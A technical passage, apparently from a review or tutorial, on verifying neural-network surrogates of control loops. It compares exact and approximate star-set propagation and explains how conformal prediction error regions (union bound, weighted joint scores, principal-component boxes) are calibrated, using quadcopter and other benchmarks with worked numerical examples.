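With the approximate method, the triangles allow h₁ to reach 0.5625 at a start of 1.75, where its true value is 0.5, while h₂ is 0. They also allow h₂ to reach 0.0625 at a start of 1.25, where both true values are 0. The resulting interval is [−0.0625, 0.5625], so the looseness is 0.125. Plain interval arithmetic gives a looser interval, [−0.25, 0.75].

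### The cost of exact propagation

Antal and colleagues tested both methods on eight networks that control a hovering drone, with two safety properties for each. The exact method proved nine of the 16 properties, disproved three, and timed out after 48 hours on each of the other four. The approximate method finished every case in about a minute or less but proved none of the properties. For one network, the exact method proved a property in 44 minutes, while the approximate method ran for 0.7 seconds without proving it.

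The amount of computation depends mainly on how many units change sign. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) relates this number to the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of time steps. It also describes a compromise that lets the user limit the complexity of the result by using triangles for selected units and treating the rest exactly.

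The 2025 networks help because they can divide the initial set into far fewer pieces than the 2024 network. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit changes sign along one flat cut through the initial set, so 24 units divide the quadcopter's six-dimensional initial set into at most 190,051 pieces. The first hidden layer of the 2024 network has 200 units, which could make about 85 billion pieces before the second layer adds more. These are upper limits, and the exact method took only 1.43 seconds for each small network, which suggests that the actual number of pieces was far below the limit.

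Iterating a one-step network sends the initial set through more layers. Over 50 steps, the 2023 quadcopter network acts like a single network with 150 hidden layers and 3,000 units. If every step split each star in two, the computation would end with 2⁵⁰ stars, or about 10¹⁵. With the approximate method, the overestimate of the reachable set can grow from step to step, as prediction errors do.

### Dividing the initial set

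An engineer can tighten the approximate method by splitting the initial set, propagating each part separately, and taking the union of the results. Over a smaller part, fewer units change sign, and those that do have a smaller range and so a smaller triangle.

In the two-unit example, cutting [1, 2] at 1.5 is enough for the approximate method to recover the exact interval. On the lower half, h₂ is always zero, and the method gives [0, 0.25]. On the upper half, the input to h₁ is always positive, and the method gives [0.25, 0.5]. The union is [0, 0.5]. Partitioning also helps the exact method because each run makes fewer cuts and the runs can be done in parallel.

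In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) combined partitioning with linear programming to analyse control loops with known equations. They reported ten times less excess than the best previous method, in half the computing time.

But the number of parts grows exponentially with dimension, since cutting each of d components into m equal pieces gives m^d parts. For a two-dimensional system with periodic motion, Hashemi and colleagues used 400 parts in 2024, equivalent to 20 pieces in each direction, and propagation took 23 seconds. For the quadcopter they used 64 parts, the number you get by cutting each of the six varying components in half.

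That run took 160 seconds, or 2.5 seconds per part. Dividing each of the six directions into twenty pieces would give 64 million parts and take about five years without parallel computing. For a system with 27 varying components, halving the range of each one gives 134 million parts. When partitioning is impossible and the initial set is too large for the exact method, Hashemi and colleagues use the approximate method without partitioning and expect a small network to limit the looseness.

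A very small initial set causes none of these problems. The 2024 paper used the exact method on a network with 140 hidden units for the unstable oscillator, whose initial set was only 0.005 wide in each direction. Propagation took 1.6 seconds and produced a single star, so no unit had split the set.

### Penalising the Lipschitz constant

Looseness from one layer passes through all later layers, and large weights there can magnify it. Suppose an enclosure is up to 0.01 too large in each unit after the first hidden layer. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 5, the excess can reach 0.05 after the next layer and 0.25 after the layer after that. Hashemi and colleagues warn that an unrestricted Lipschitz constant can make the resulting bounds trivial.

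In 2024 they therefore added a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant during training. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018), Gouk, Frank and colleagues developed this technique to prevent overfitting. The exact constant is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. If the distance between two states is the largest difference in any component, a layer can stretch distances by at most the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one of its units. ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of these largest sums over all layers bounds the constant of the whole network, and training can keep this product small. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists several alternatives, including penalties on the network's gradients and restrictions on its activation functions or architecture.

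Too strong a penalty makes the surrogate inaccurate. Suppose two starts 0.1 apart lead to altitudes 0.5 apart in the real loop. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 3 must predict altitudes at most 0.3 apart, so at least one of its predictions is wrong by 0.1 or more. The penalty should therefore remove only the steepness that the network doesn't need to match the loop.

### Skipping time steps

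Hashemi and colleagues found it impractical to train a single network to output all 1,200 numbers of a hovering quadcopter's trajectory. In 2024 they trained on every second time step, which reduced the output to 600 numbers, and interpolated the rest.

Interpolation is linear, so they could build it into the network. They multiplied the last layer by a 1,200 × 600 matrix, which turned the trained [12, 200, 400, 600] network into a [12, 200, 400, 1200] network. For example, if a skipped step is halfway between two trained ones, the matrix can average the predictions for those two. The interpolation adds no hidden units, so it creates no new sign changes.

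Linear interpolation between trained points works well for smooth motion. The path of a craft with constant acceleration a differs from a straight line between two points T seconds apart by at most aT²/8. With trained points 0.1 seconds apart and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the difference is about one millimetre. The guarantee does not depend on this estimate, because the calibration compares all 1,200 numbers with the simulated trajectory and poor interpolation therefore increases the conformal radius.

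In 2025 Hashemi and colleagues trained a network for every tenth step and interpolated between the networks themselves. If F₅₀₀ and F₅₁₀ are the networks for steps 500 and 510, the network for step 503 is

F₅₀₃ = 0.7F₅₀₀ + 0.3F₅₁₀.

This combination needs the hidden units of both networks, so two networks of size [12, 24, 12] make one of size [12, 48, 12]. Propagating the initial set through the interpolated networks is harder than through the trained ones, but the interpolated networks require no training.

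### Published run times

The quadcopter appears in all three papers with the same initial set and a horizon of five seconds, so it offers the most direct comparison. The 2023 version has 50 time steps, and the later ones have 100.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One-step network, iterated | One network for the whole trajectory | One network per time step |
| Layers | [12, 20, 20, 20, 12] | [12, 200, 400, 1200] | 100 × [12, 24, 12] |
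| Errors compound | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden units before the last prediction | 3,000 | 600 | 24 |
| Training time | 145 minutes | 124 minutes | 66 minutes or less |
| Propagation method | Exact | Approximate, 64 parts | Exact |
| Propagation time | About 7 seconds | 160 seconds | About 143 seconds |

The 2025 figures are the average time per network multiplied by 100. The elapsed training time may have been much less than 66 minutes because 18 processors worked in parallel.

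In the 2023 result, exact propagation through 3,000 units took surprisingly little time, about seven seconds, so few of those units can have changed sign. The 2024 network removed compounding error but was too large for exact propagation. The small networks of 2025 made exact propagation possible again, in slightly less time than the approximate method had taken.

One of the two other systems in the 2023 paper is an adaptive cruise controller, whose six-dimensional state describes a leading and a following car. Hashemi and colleagues iterated a [6, 32, 32, 32, 6] network for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Training took two hours, and exact propagation took 9 to 11 seconds.

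The other is the Laub–Loomis system, a seven-dimensional model of enzyme activity that is a standard reachability benchmark and has no neural controller. The surrogate network had the layers [7, 20, 20, 20, 7], and the horizon was 200 steps of 0.01 seconds. Hashemi and colleagues chose the approximate method because the horizon was so long. Training took two and a half hours, and propagation took 50 to 94 seconds across ten runs. The runs differed only in ε, which does not affect propagation, so the variation in time probably comes from the computer rather than the method.

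They used Laub–Loomis to compare their flowpipe with one from the sound tool CORA. To make this possible, they left out the noise and gave CORA the exact equations, while their own method used only simulated trajectories. They plotted the two results together but reported neither widths nor a run time for CORA. The guarantees also differ, since CORA's set contains every trajectory and theirs may miss 1% of them.

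The long-horizon experiments in the 2025 paper would have been difficult with a single network. In one experiment, a quadcopter flies to a sequence of goals over five seconds, and the simulator records its state 1,000 times per second. Hashemi and colleagues analysed the states from steps 500 to 5,000, a total of 54,012 numbers. To predict them all, a single network with 400 units in its last hidden layer would need more than 21 million weights in the output layer alone.

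They instead trained 451 small networks and obtained the other 4,050 by interpolation. Training took about 34 seconds per network, or a little over four hours in sequence. Exact propagation took 0.03 seconds per network, or 135 seconds for all 4,501. Propagation was much faster per network than in the hovering task, but the tasks and their initial sets were different.

The largest example is a 27-dimensional model of a car's powertrain that switches between three sets of equations and is highly sensitive to noise. The two-second horizon was divided into 4,000 steps. Hashemi and colleagues trained 400 networks of size [27, 54, 27], again one for every tenth step, and each took about 41 seconds to train. The initial set was too large for exact propagation, so they used the approximate method, which took 0.064 seconds per network, or a little over four minutes in total. The resulting flowpipe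 covers 108,000 numbers, 27 for each step.

### When a more accurate network gives a wider flowpipe

A larger network may predict more accurately and still give a wider flowpipe. The flowpipe's width is the width of the surrogate's true image plus the looseness and twice the radius. If two surrogates have equally wide images, the more accurate one gives a narrower flowpipe only if its additional looseness is less than twice the reduction in radius.

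Suppose a small network has a true image 0.50 wide and a radius of 0.12, and exact propagation is possible. The flowpipe is 0.50 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.74 wide. A larger network reduces the radius to 0.10, but only the approximate method can handle it, and that method adds 0.06 of looseness. The flowpipe is then 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.76 wide. The larger network would give a narrower flowpipe only if partitioning or a Lipschitz penalty reduced the looseness below 0.04.

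The engineer can estimate the looseness before calibration by evaluating the surrogate at many starting states, which needs no simulation. These predictions all lie inside the surrogate's true image, so the width of the computed enclosure minus the width of their range is an upper limit on the looseness. If this limit is small compared with the training errors, a more accurate network is likely to help. If it stays large as the engineer adds more starting states, a smaller network or a finer partition is more promising.

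Huang and colleagues used the extreme case, a linear surrogate, which they fitted by least squares. They propagated the initial set through it with zonotopes. A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so this step adds no looseness in any dimension. A linear surrogate suited their five-dimensional system, which was itself linear, but its errors on a strongly nonlinear loop could make the radius very large.

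Hashemi and colleagues give two reasons why the 2025 quadcopter flowpipe is tighter than the 2024 one. The small networks allowed exact propagation, and a score based on principal components shrank the error region. They did not test these changes separately, so their comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of networks.

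## One error score for the whole trajectory

The conformal rule bounds a single number, but a trajectory has nK prediction errors, and the flowpipe needs a bound on all of them at once.

### A separate bound for each error

The 2023 method of Hashemi and colleagues treats every entry of the trajectory vector, such as the altitude at step 50, as a component of its own. For component j, the engineer sorts the absolute errors |e_j| of the L calibration trajectories. The radius r_j is the error of rank ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε/(nK))⌉. This is the usual conformal rule at a much smaller miscoverage level, so

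Pr[|e_j| > r_j] ≤ ε/(nK).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This fact, the *union bound*, holds however the events depend on each other. Adding up the nK inequalities gives

Pr[|e_j| > r_j for some j] ≤ nK × ε/(nK) = ε.

With probability at least 1 − ε, all the errors therefore lie in a box that extends r_j in both directions along axis j. This box is the error region to which we apply the containment theorem.

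The union bound is more conservative than necessary if large errors tend to occur in the same flights. Suppose each of two errors exceeds its radius in 10% of flights. Then 20% of flights have an error outside the box if the two never exceed their radii in the same flight, but only 10% do if they always exceed them together. The union bound is 20% in both cases.

### One score for all errors

The joint score is the largest error after each one has its own scale:

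R = max over j of |e_j|/ω_j.

The weights ω_j are positive numbers that the engineer fixes before calibration. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues proposed this score with one weight per time step in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023). They measured the error at each step as the straight-line distance between the predicted and true values. In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues gave every component its own weight, because a state mixes quantities such as position and velocity whose errors can differ greatly in size.

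*Joint coverage theorem.* With probability at least 1 − ε, every error satisfies |e_j| ≤ ω_j R(p), where R(p) is the conformal radius of the joint score.

*Proof.* Since R is the largest of the ratios |e_j|/ω_j, R ≤ R(p) holds exactly when |e_j|/ω_j ≤ R(p) for every j. By the conformal rule, this event has probability at least 1 − ε.

One quantile thus covers all nK components, however they depend on each other. The error region is again a box, and inflation adds 2ω_j R(p) to the reachable set's width in component j. Doubling all the weights halves every score and leaves the box unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

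For the nine draws from the one-state loop, with ε = 0.2 and two components, the union bound allows each error a miscoverage of 0.1. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the radius for each component is the largest of its nine errors. This gives 0.130 for x(1), from draw 8, and 0.105 for x(2), from draw 6. The joint score with equal weights gives 0.105 for both, as before.

| | Union bound | Joint score |
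|---|---|---|
| Radius for x(1) | 0.130 | 0.105 |
| Radius for x(2) | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Width of the flowpipe for x(1) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Width of the flowpipe for x(2) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Probability that a new error lies in the box | 88.3% | 81.6% |

The last row comes from the example's known distributions. The union bound's box must contain all nine draws, although the guarantee is for only 80% coverage.

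### When the joint score makes the flowpipe narrower

The joint score always needs less calibration data than the union bound. The union bound requires estimating an error's quantile at level ε/(nK), which takes enough trajectories to observe very rare errors. For the quadcopter at ε = 0.0001, that means millions of trajectories instead of thousands.

The joint score may also reduce width, depending on how the errors are correlated. To isolate this effect, suppose there is enough calibration data for every radius to equal the true quantile. Let the quadcopter's 1,200 errors be Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, and let ε = 0.05.

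Under the union bound, each error can exceed its radius with probability 0.05/1,200 = 0.0000417, which gives a radius of 4.098σ. For the joint score, if the errors are independent, the probability that all of them stay inside is the product of the individual probabilities. Each error can then exceed its radius with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/1,200) = 0.0000427, which gives a radius of 4.092σ. The two boxes are almost the same size because independent rare events seldom coincide, so the sum of their probabilities is only slightly larger than the probability that at least one occurs.

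If the errors are perfectly correlated, all 1,200 are the same number, and the joint score gives the ordinary 95% radius of 1.96σ. The union bound still gives 4.098σ, which is more than twice as large.

Intermediate cases are easy to compute if the errors form independent groups and are identical within each group:

| Independent groups | Joint score | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200, all errors independent | 4.09σ | 4.10σ |
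| 100, one for each time step | 3.47σ | 4.10σ |
| 12, one for each state component | 2.86σ | 4.10σ |
| 1, all errors identical | 1.96σ | 4.10σ |

In a control loop, the correlation between errors at different steps depends largely on how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. The one-state loop halves its state at every step, so only 3% of a disturbance remains after five steps, and errors far apart in time are nearly independent. Its first two errors have a correlation of 0.43 because the disturbance w(0) affects both. If a surrogate predicts too low a drift speed for some starts, the position errors from those starts have the same sign at every step and are strongly correlated.

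The union bound's radius also grows with the sampling rate. If the simulator records the same five seconds 1,000 times per second, the quadcopter has 60,000 errors instead of 1,200, and the radius rises from 4.10σ to about 4.93σ. The joint radius should hardly change, because errors a millisecond apart are almost equal.

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the two approaches on predictors of pedestrian paths and of an F-16's altitude, and the joint score gave much smaller regions. This is plausible for pedestrians, since someone who walks faster than predicted gets further from the prediction at every step. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues compared only the amount of calibration data for the quadcopter, so their result does not show how much the joint score reduced the width.

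### Why equal weights waste width

With equal weights, the result depends on the units. Suppose a craft's altitude error has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and its pitch error 0.01 radians, both Gaussian and independent. At 95% coverage, the equal-weight radius is 0.098. The altitude error almost entirely determines this radius, so the pitch interval extends 9.8 standard deviations to each side.

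If the engineer records pitch in degrees, the same pitch error has a standard deviation of 0.57. Pitch then determines the radius, which becomes 1.12, and the altitude interval grows from ±0.098 metres to ±1.12 metres. Weights equal to the standard deviations prevent this because each weight changes units along with its error. They give ±0.112 metres and ±0.022 radians in either case.

Errors that grow with time cause a similar problem. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that, with equal weights, the late errors dominate the score and make the region too large at the early steps.

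For example, suppose an altitude error starts at zero and every step adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre. After k steps, the error's standard deviation is √k centimetres. The table gives the radii in centimetres for a horizon of ten steps and 95% coverage.

| | Step 1 | Step 10 | Average over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 2.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Joint score, equal weights | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
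| Joint score, ω_k = √k | 2.6 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

With equal weights, the joint score is worse on average than the union bound, even though the errors are correlated. With weights proportional to the standard deviations, its intervals are about 9% narrower than the union bound's at every step. But equal weights give the narrowest interval at step 10, so they are the better choice if the only obstacle is near the end of the flight.

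### Why the calibration set cannot choose the weights

Choosing the weights that give the smallest box on the calibration set can reduce coverage below the required 80%. The box with the smallest total radius that contains eight of the nine draws has radius 0.095 in x(1) and 0.105 in x(2). It is smaller than the conformal box, but it contains a new error with probability only 77.5%.

One low value would be weak evidence by itself, but the choice is biased because the engineer shaped the box around these nine draws and not around the new trajectory. The new trajectory's score is therefore no longer exchangeable with theirs.

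### Scaling by the largest training error

A simple choice is the largest error that component j has in the training set:

ω_j = max over training trajectories i of |e_ij|.

Hashemi and colleagues used this rule in 2024 for a surrogate they trained in the ordinary way, on mean squared error. The rule needs no optimisation or extra data, and it adjusts to units and to growth over time. But each weight depends on a single trajectory, so one unusual flight can widen a component at one time step.

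In the one-state example, both errors have a maximum possible value of 0.15. With a large training set, this rule would therefore give them almost equal weights, so using equal weights does little harm there.

### Optimising the weights

Scaling makes the errors comparable across time steps, but it does not minimise the size of the region. Cleaveland and colleagues use half of a split dataset to look for the smallest region and keep the other half for calibration. They write the weights as α_t = 1/ω_t and choose them to minimise the empirical (1 − ε) quantile of the scores, subject to α₁ + … + α_K = 1. Without this constraint, setting every α_t to zero would make the score zero. They prove that the best weights are all positive if none of the errors is exactly zero.

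The maximum and the quantile both make this optimisation problem hard. Encoding the maximum exactly requires a binary variable for each error, to mark whether it is the largest in its trajectory. A linear program can compute the quantile, as Lindemann and colleagues explain, but here that program is nested inside another minimisation.

Cleaveland and colleagues replace the inner program with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. Some of these are complementarity conditions, which require at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. They then drop the yes-or-no variables, which leaves a linear complementarity program, and prove that the optimal value stays the same. For the quadcopter, with 1,200 components and a batch of 2,000 trajectories, this program would contain constraints for 2.4 million errors.

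Their objective also has a less obvious consequence. If C is the quantile, the radius at step t is r_t = C/α_t. Since the α_t add up to one,

1/C = 1/r₁ + … + 1/r_K.

Minimising C therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the small ones. For example, it selects radii of 1 and 4 at two steps over radii of 2 and 2.2, although the first pair has a larger average (2.5 instead of 2.1). An engineer who wants a small average width needs a different objective.

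### Learning the weights with the network

In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues instead trained the weights and the surrogate together by gradient descent. Training also adjusts a number q, which a quantile loss keeps close to the required quantile of the training scores. The other part of the training objective is

q(ω₁ + … + ω_nK),

which is the sum of the radii. A larger ω_j widens the region in component j, but it lowers the score of every flight in which that component has the largest scaled error. It is worthwhile if q falls enough to make up for the extra width.

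For the altitude and pitch errors above, the smallest sum of radii is 0.128, with ±0.101 metres and ±0.027 radians. Weights equal to the standard deviations give 0.134, so optimising the weights reduces the sum by only 5% here. The sum adds metres to radians, so the optimal weights still depend on the choice of units.

For the time steps that the quadcopter's surrogate skipped in training, Hashemi and colleagues interpolated the weights as well as the predictions.

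### The closed-form update

After training, Hashemi and colleagues reduce the weights further with a fresh batch of trajectories. They compute each trajectory's score R_i with the trained weights and then look for the smallest weights that leave all these scores unchanged. A score does not rise as long as |e_ij|/ω_j ≤ R_i for every component, or ω_j ≥ |e_ij|/R_i. The smallest weight that satisfies this for the whole batch is

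ω_j = max over i of |e_ij|/R_i.

The old weights also satisfy these inequalities, so no weight can increase. The scores do not fall either, because in each trajectory the component that sets the score has |e_ij|/R_i equal to its old weight, and that weight therefore has to stay the same.

Suppose three flights have altitude errors of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.08 metres and pitch errors of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.012 radians. With both weights equal to 1, the scores are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.08. Dividing each flight's pitch error by its score gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.15. The pitch weight falls to the largest of these ratios, 0.5, while the altitude weight stays at 1. This halves the pitch radius without changing any score.

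The update cannot help a component that has the largest scaled error in even one trajectory of the batch. In the one-state example, each of the two errors is often the larger, so the update would leave equal weights unchanged.

The update is also more conservative than necessary. The second flight determined the pitch weight even though it had the lowest score. If the conformal radius is 0.10, a pitch weight of 0.2 is enough to keep all three flights in the box, because 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020. The update preserves every score, but the size of the box depends only on which scores fall below the radius.

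A new trajectory can have a larger ratio than any in the batch, which raises its score. By the same ranking argument as in the conformal rule, the probability of this in a given component is at most 1/(N + 1) for a batch of N trajectories, and the probability of it in at least one component is at most nK/(N + 1). For the quadcopter's batch of 2,000, the second bound is 60%, so the update may raise many scores, though perhaps only slightly. The guarantee still holds because the calibration set is separate and its scores rise in the same way. But a small batch can lead to a larger conformal radius, which cancels some of the update's reduction in width.

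### The van der Pol experiment

Hashemi and colleagues tested the update on the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, the unstable two-dimensional system with the very small initial set. They computed one flowpipe with the update and one without it, both at ε = 0.0001. Each trajectory had 50 steps and therefore 100 error components. The batch for the update contained 50,000 trajectories, so the update could raise at most 0.2% of the scores. It took 6.4 seconds.

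The flowpipe with the update was tighter and kept the required coverage: 99.99% of 300,000 new scores were within the radius, and 99.99% of 10,000 new trajectories were in the flowpipe. Hashemi and colleagues plot the two flowpipes but give no widths, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Both flowpipes used weights from training, so the experiment does not show how much those weights improve on equal ones.

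The region is an axis-aligned box for any choice of weights. The rotated regions that Hashemi and colleagues introduced in 2025 can fit correlated errors more closely.

### Weights without a separate batch

Two recent papers on conformal regression with several outputs show how to use the calibration set for both the weights and the radius without losing the guarantee. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, subtract the mean from each component's absolute error and divide by the standard deviation. The scores would not be exchangeable if these statistics came from the calibration set alone, but they would be if the statistics also included the new trajectory, because reordering the L + 1 trajectories would not change the statistics.

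The new error is unknown, so Fan and Sesia consider every possible value and return a box large enough for any of them. Their first version applies one worst case throughout, which makes the box very loose. They tighten it by treating ranges of the new error separately, using a shortcut to avoid checking every combination of ranges.

They tested the method on simulated data with ten outputs and independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 1 to 10. The calibration sets had between 30 and 500 points, and the target was 90%. Their method came close to the target and gave the smallest boxes among the methods that reached it. Splitting the calibration data gave much larger boxes when there were fewer than 100 points. The unweighted maximum did badly at every sample size. Even with unlimited calibration data, its box for these noise levels has about 180 times the volume of a box with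 proportional weights, or 1.7 times the width in an average direction. When all ten outputs had the same noise, the unweighted maximum was best and their method was a close second.

Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, use a quantile of each component's errors as its weight. For the nine draws at the 80% level, the weight would be the eighth smallest of ten errors, the original nine plus the new one. Whatever the new error is, this weight lies between the seventh and eighth smallest of the original nine, which are 0.075 and 0.095 for x(1) and 0.080 and 0.085 for x(2).

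To be safe, Rousseau and Messoudi compute the scores with the lower values, which makes the scores as large as possible. The eighth smallest score is 1.3125, from draw 6. Multiplying it by the upper values gives radii of 0.125 and 0.112. This box is valid, although all nine draws helped to set both its shape and size. It is larger than the equal-weight box because the two errors were already similar in size and neighbouring values in such a short list are far apart.

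Rousseau and Messoudi tested the method on 29 datasets with up to 16 outputs. On the four datasets with 16 outputs, the unweighted box was between 5% and 56% wider than theirs in an average direction at the 90% level. Their box also ranked better on average than Fan and Sesia's method, which did comparatively worse as the number of outputs grew. But on a water-quality dataset with 14 outputs, even the unweighted maximum gave a smaller box than Rousseau and Messoudi's.

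Both guarantees carry over to trajectories because they require only exchangeable error vectors, which independent flights provide. Rousseau and Messoudi leave time series to future work, but they mean non-exchangeable data. The boxes do not depend on the initial state, so an engineer can add them to a surrogate flowpipe in the usual way.

Their efficiency at trajectory size is less certain. Neither paper tests anything close to 1,200 components. The computation in Fan and Sesia's method grows with the square of the number of components, so 1,200 components need 14,400 times as much as ten. Rousseau and Messoudi also offer a tighter region made of up to 2^d boxes for d outputs, which is too many to compute at d = 1,200. Their single box takes little computation, but their recommended quantile level of 1 − ε is a problem when ε is very small. With 20,000 trajectories and ε = 0.0001, each weight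 would lie between the second- and third-largest errors, which can differ noticeably. A lower quantile level would reduce this gap.

For a simulated loop, the possible saving is also small. The quadcopter's extra batch of 2,000 trajectories was about 3% of the 62,000 that Hashemi and colleagues used for training, weights and calibration, and scaling by training errors needs no extra batch. These methods are more promising when each trajectory is a real test flight and only a few hundred are available.

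## Rotated, shifted and state-dependent error regions

Weights change the proportions of the error box, but its centre stays at zero and its sides stay parallel to the axes. Both restrictions make the box larger than necessary, even in the one-state example. The surrogate's first error averages 0.025 because its predictions are too low for almost every start, and the two errors tend to have the same sign.

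If the errors in one component always lie between b − r and b + r, an interval centred at b covers them with a width of 2r, while an interval centred at zero must have a width of 2(r + |b|). Training on mean squared error normally removes most of a constant bias, because adjusting the constant term of each output lowers the loss. Some bias may remain if training stops early. Interpolation between time steps can add more, because a straight line between two points on a bend always passes on the inside of the bend.

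When errors in different coordinates are correlated, parts of the box contain almost none of them. For example, if a craft that drifts further east than predicted usually also drifts further north, the errors lie along a diagonal and leave two of the box's four corners nearly empty.

Zero-centred, aligned boxes remain common. Huang and colleagues use one with weights equal to the standard deviations of the training errors, and *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* uses one with a weight for each component at each time step.

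### The principal-component score

In PCA-DDReach, Hashemi and colleagues remove both restrictions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They divide the trajectory into segments, each with its own network, and build the score as follows.

1. For each segment, compute the errors of all training trajectories, their mean ē and their covariance matrix Σ. This matrix holds the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair.
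2. Compute the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of Σ. These are perpendicular unit vectors, and the training errors are uncorrelated when measured along them.
3. For any trajectory with error vector e, subtract the mean and measure the rest along the new axes: r_j = v_j · (e − ē).
4. Set the weight ω_j to the largest |r_j| in the training set.
5. Take the largest |r_j|/ω_j over all axes and all segments as the trajectory's score.

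A fresh calibration set then gives the conformal radius R(p) in the usual way. A score is at most R(p) exactly when |r_j| ≤ ω_j R(p) for every j, so the error region consists of all points

e = ē + r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … with |r_j| ≤ ω_j R(p).

This is a box with its centre at ē and its sides along the eigenvectors. It is also a star set with centre ē, basis vectors v_j and two linear inequalities for each coefficient. Adding it to the surrogate flowpipe again means adding the centres, joining the lists of basis vectors and keeping both sets of inequalities. The containment theorem still applies because it holds for any error region.

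### An example with two correlated errors

Suppose a surrogate predicts a craft's eastward and northward position at one time step. In four training flights, its errors in centimetres are (5.4, 4.8), (6.6, 3.2), (−2.6, −1.2) and (−1.4, −2.8). Their mean is (2, 1). The variances are 16.36 and 9.64, and the covariance is 11.52, which gives a correlation of 0.92.

The eigenvectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Along these axes, the four errors become (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), so the weights are 5 and 1.

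Four calibration flights have errors of (7.1, 4.2), (−2.7, −1.9), (3.0, 3.0) and (1.8, −0.4). Subtracting the mean from the first error gives (5.1, 3.2), which is (6, −0.5) along the new axes, so its score is 6/5 = 1.2. The other scores are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. With ε = 0.2, the rank is ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the radius is the largest of the four scores, 1.2. The error region is a slanted rectangle 12 centimetres long and 2.4 centimetres wide.

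The table compares it with two aligned boxes calibrated on the same flights. Their weights are also the largest training values, measured from each box's centre. The last column gives the extent perpendicular to the northeast direction.

| Error region | Area (cm²) | Eastward width (cm) | Northward width (cm) | Width across a northeast line (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, centred at zero | 146.6 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 17.3 |
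| Aligned, centred at the mean | 85.9 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| Rotated, centred at the mean | 28.8 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

### Why rotation does not narrow the intervals

Rotation cut the area by two thirds but made the eastward and northward intervals slightly wider. This can happen with any errors, because some axis-aligned box always gives intervals at least as narrow as those of the rotated region.

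This follows from comparing the rotated box with the smallest aligned box that encloses it and has the same centre. Both boxes have the same interval in every component. Recalibrating with the aligned box's proportions as weights cannot raise any trajectory's score, because every error inside a scaled copy of the rotated box also lies inside the equally scaled copy of the aligned box. The conformal radius is therefore no larger, and no interval is wider.

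In the example, this construction gives weights of 4.6 and 3.8, the same as in the table's middle row, and the radius falls from 1.2 to 1.11. The argument also works for ellipsoids and other convex shapes, and it extends to the inflated flowpipe because widths add under Minkowski sums.

Shifting the box can narrow the intervals, as the first two rows show. Rotating it helps with requirements that combine several components. For example, a craft flying beside a wall that runs northeast needs a small error perpendicular to the wall, and the rotated box is less than a third as wide as the aligned one in that direction. A limit on position plus stopping distance also combines components, because stopping distance depends on velocity.

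The rotated box also captures only correlations within a segment. Hashemi and colleagues' experiments used segments of one time step, so the box's orientation does not reflect that a craft higher than predicted at step 50 is therefore also too high at step 51. Longer segments would include such correlations but require much larger covariance matrices. The quadcopter task has 54,012 predicted numbers, but the errors of 20,000 training trajectories span fewer than 20,000 directions. A single segment covering the whole trajectory would therefore leave most directions with no training error, and their weights would be zero.

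### The quadcopter comparison

Hashemi and colleagues compared the new method with their 2024 method on the hovering quadcopter, at 99.99% coverage over 100 time steps. They used 42,000 trajectories for training and 20,000 for calibration, and computing the error region took 2.08 seconds. They plotted both flowpipes for each of the 12 state components and found the new method's flowpipe tighter, but they gave no widths.

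In the comparison, the new method differed from the 2024 method in how it set the weights, as well as in its score and exact propagation. The 2024 method learned the weights during training, while the new one took them from the largest training errors. The small networks may also have predicted more accurately.

The plots show intervals for single components, so rotation alone cannot explain why these intervals are narrower than those of a well-weighted box with the same centre. More likely explanations are exact propagation, more accurate predictions, the shifted centre and better weights.

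A fairer test would calibrate each score with each surrogate, which gives four flowpipes. This would need no new training or propagation, since the score affects neither, and the conformal step takes about two seconds.

PCA-DDReach does not compare its error region with an unrotated box in the other two experiments. One is the long quadcopter flight, where the error region took 117 seconds to compute. The other is the powertrain, with 95% coverage and an allowance for noise covariance that is 20% larger in the real system than in the simulator. That allowance raises the rank from 9,501 to 9,902 out of 10,000 calibration scores, so the region has to include rarer and larger errors. Hashemi and colleagues say they sought a tighter error region because such allowances widen it.

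### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid uses the same mean and covariance but has no corners. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) credits Johnstone and Cox with formalising ellipsoidal conformal regions in 2021. The score is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

d = √((e − ē)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − ē)),

which measures how far an error is from the mean relative to the spread in each direction. For a single error it is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

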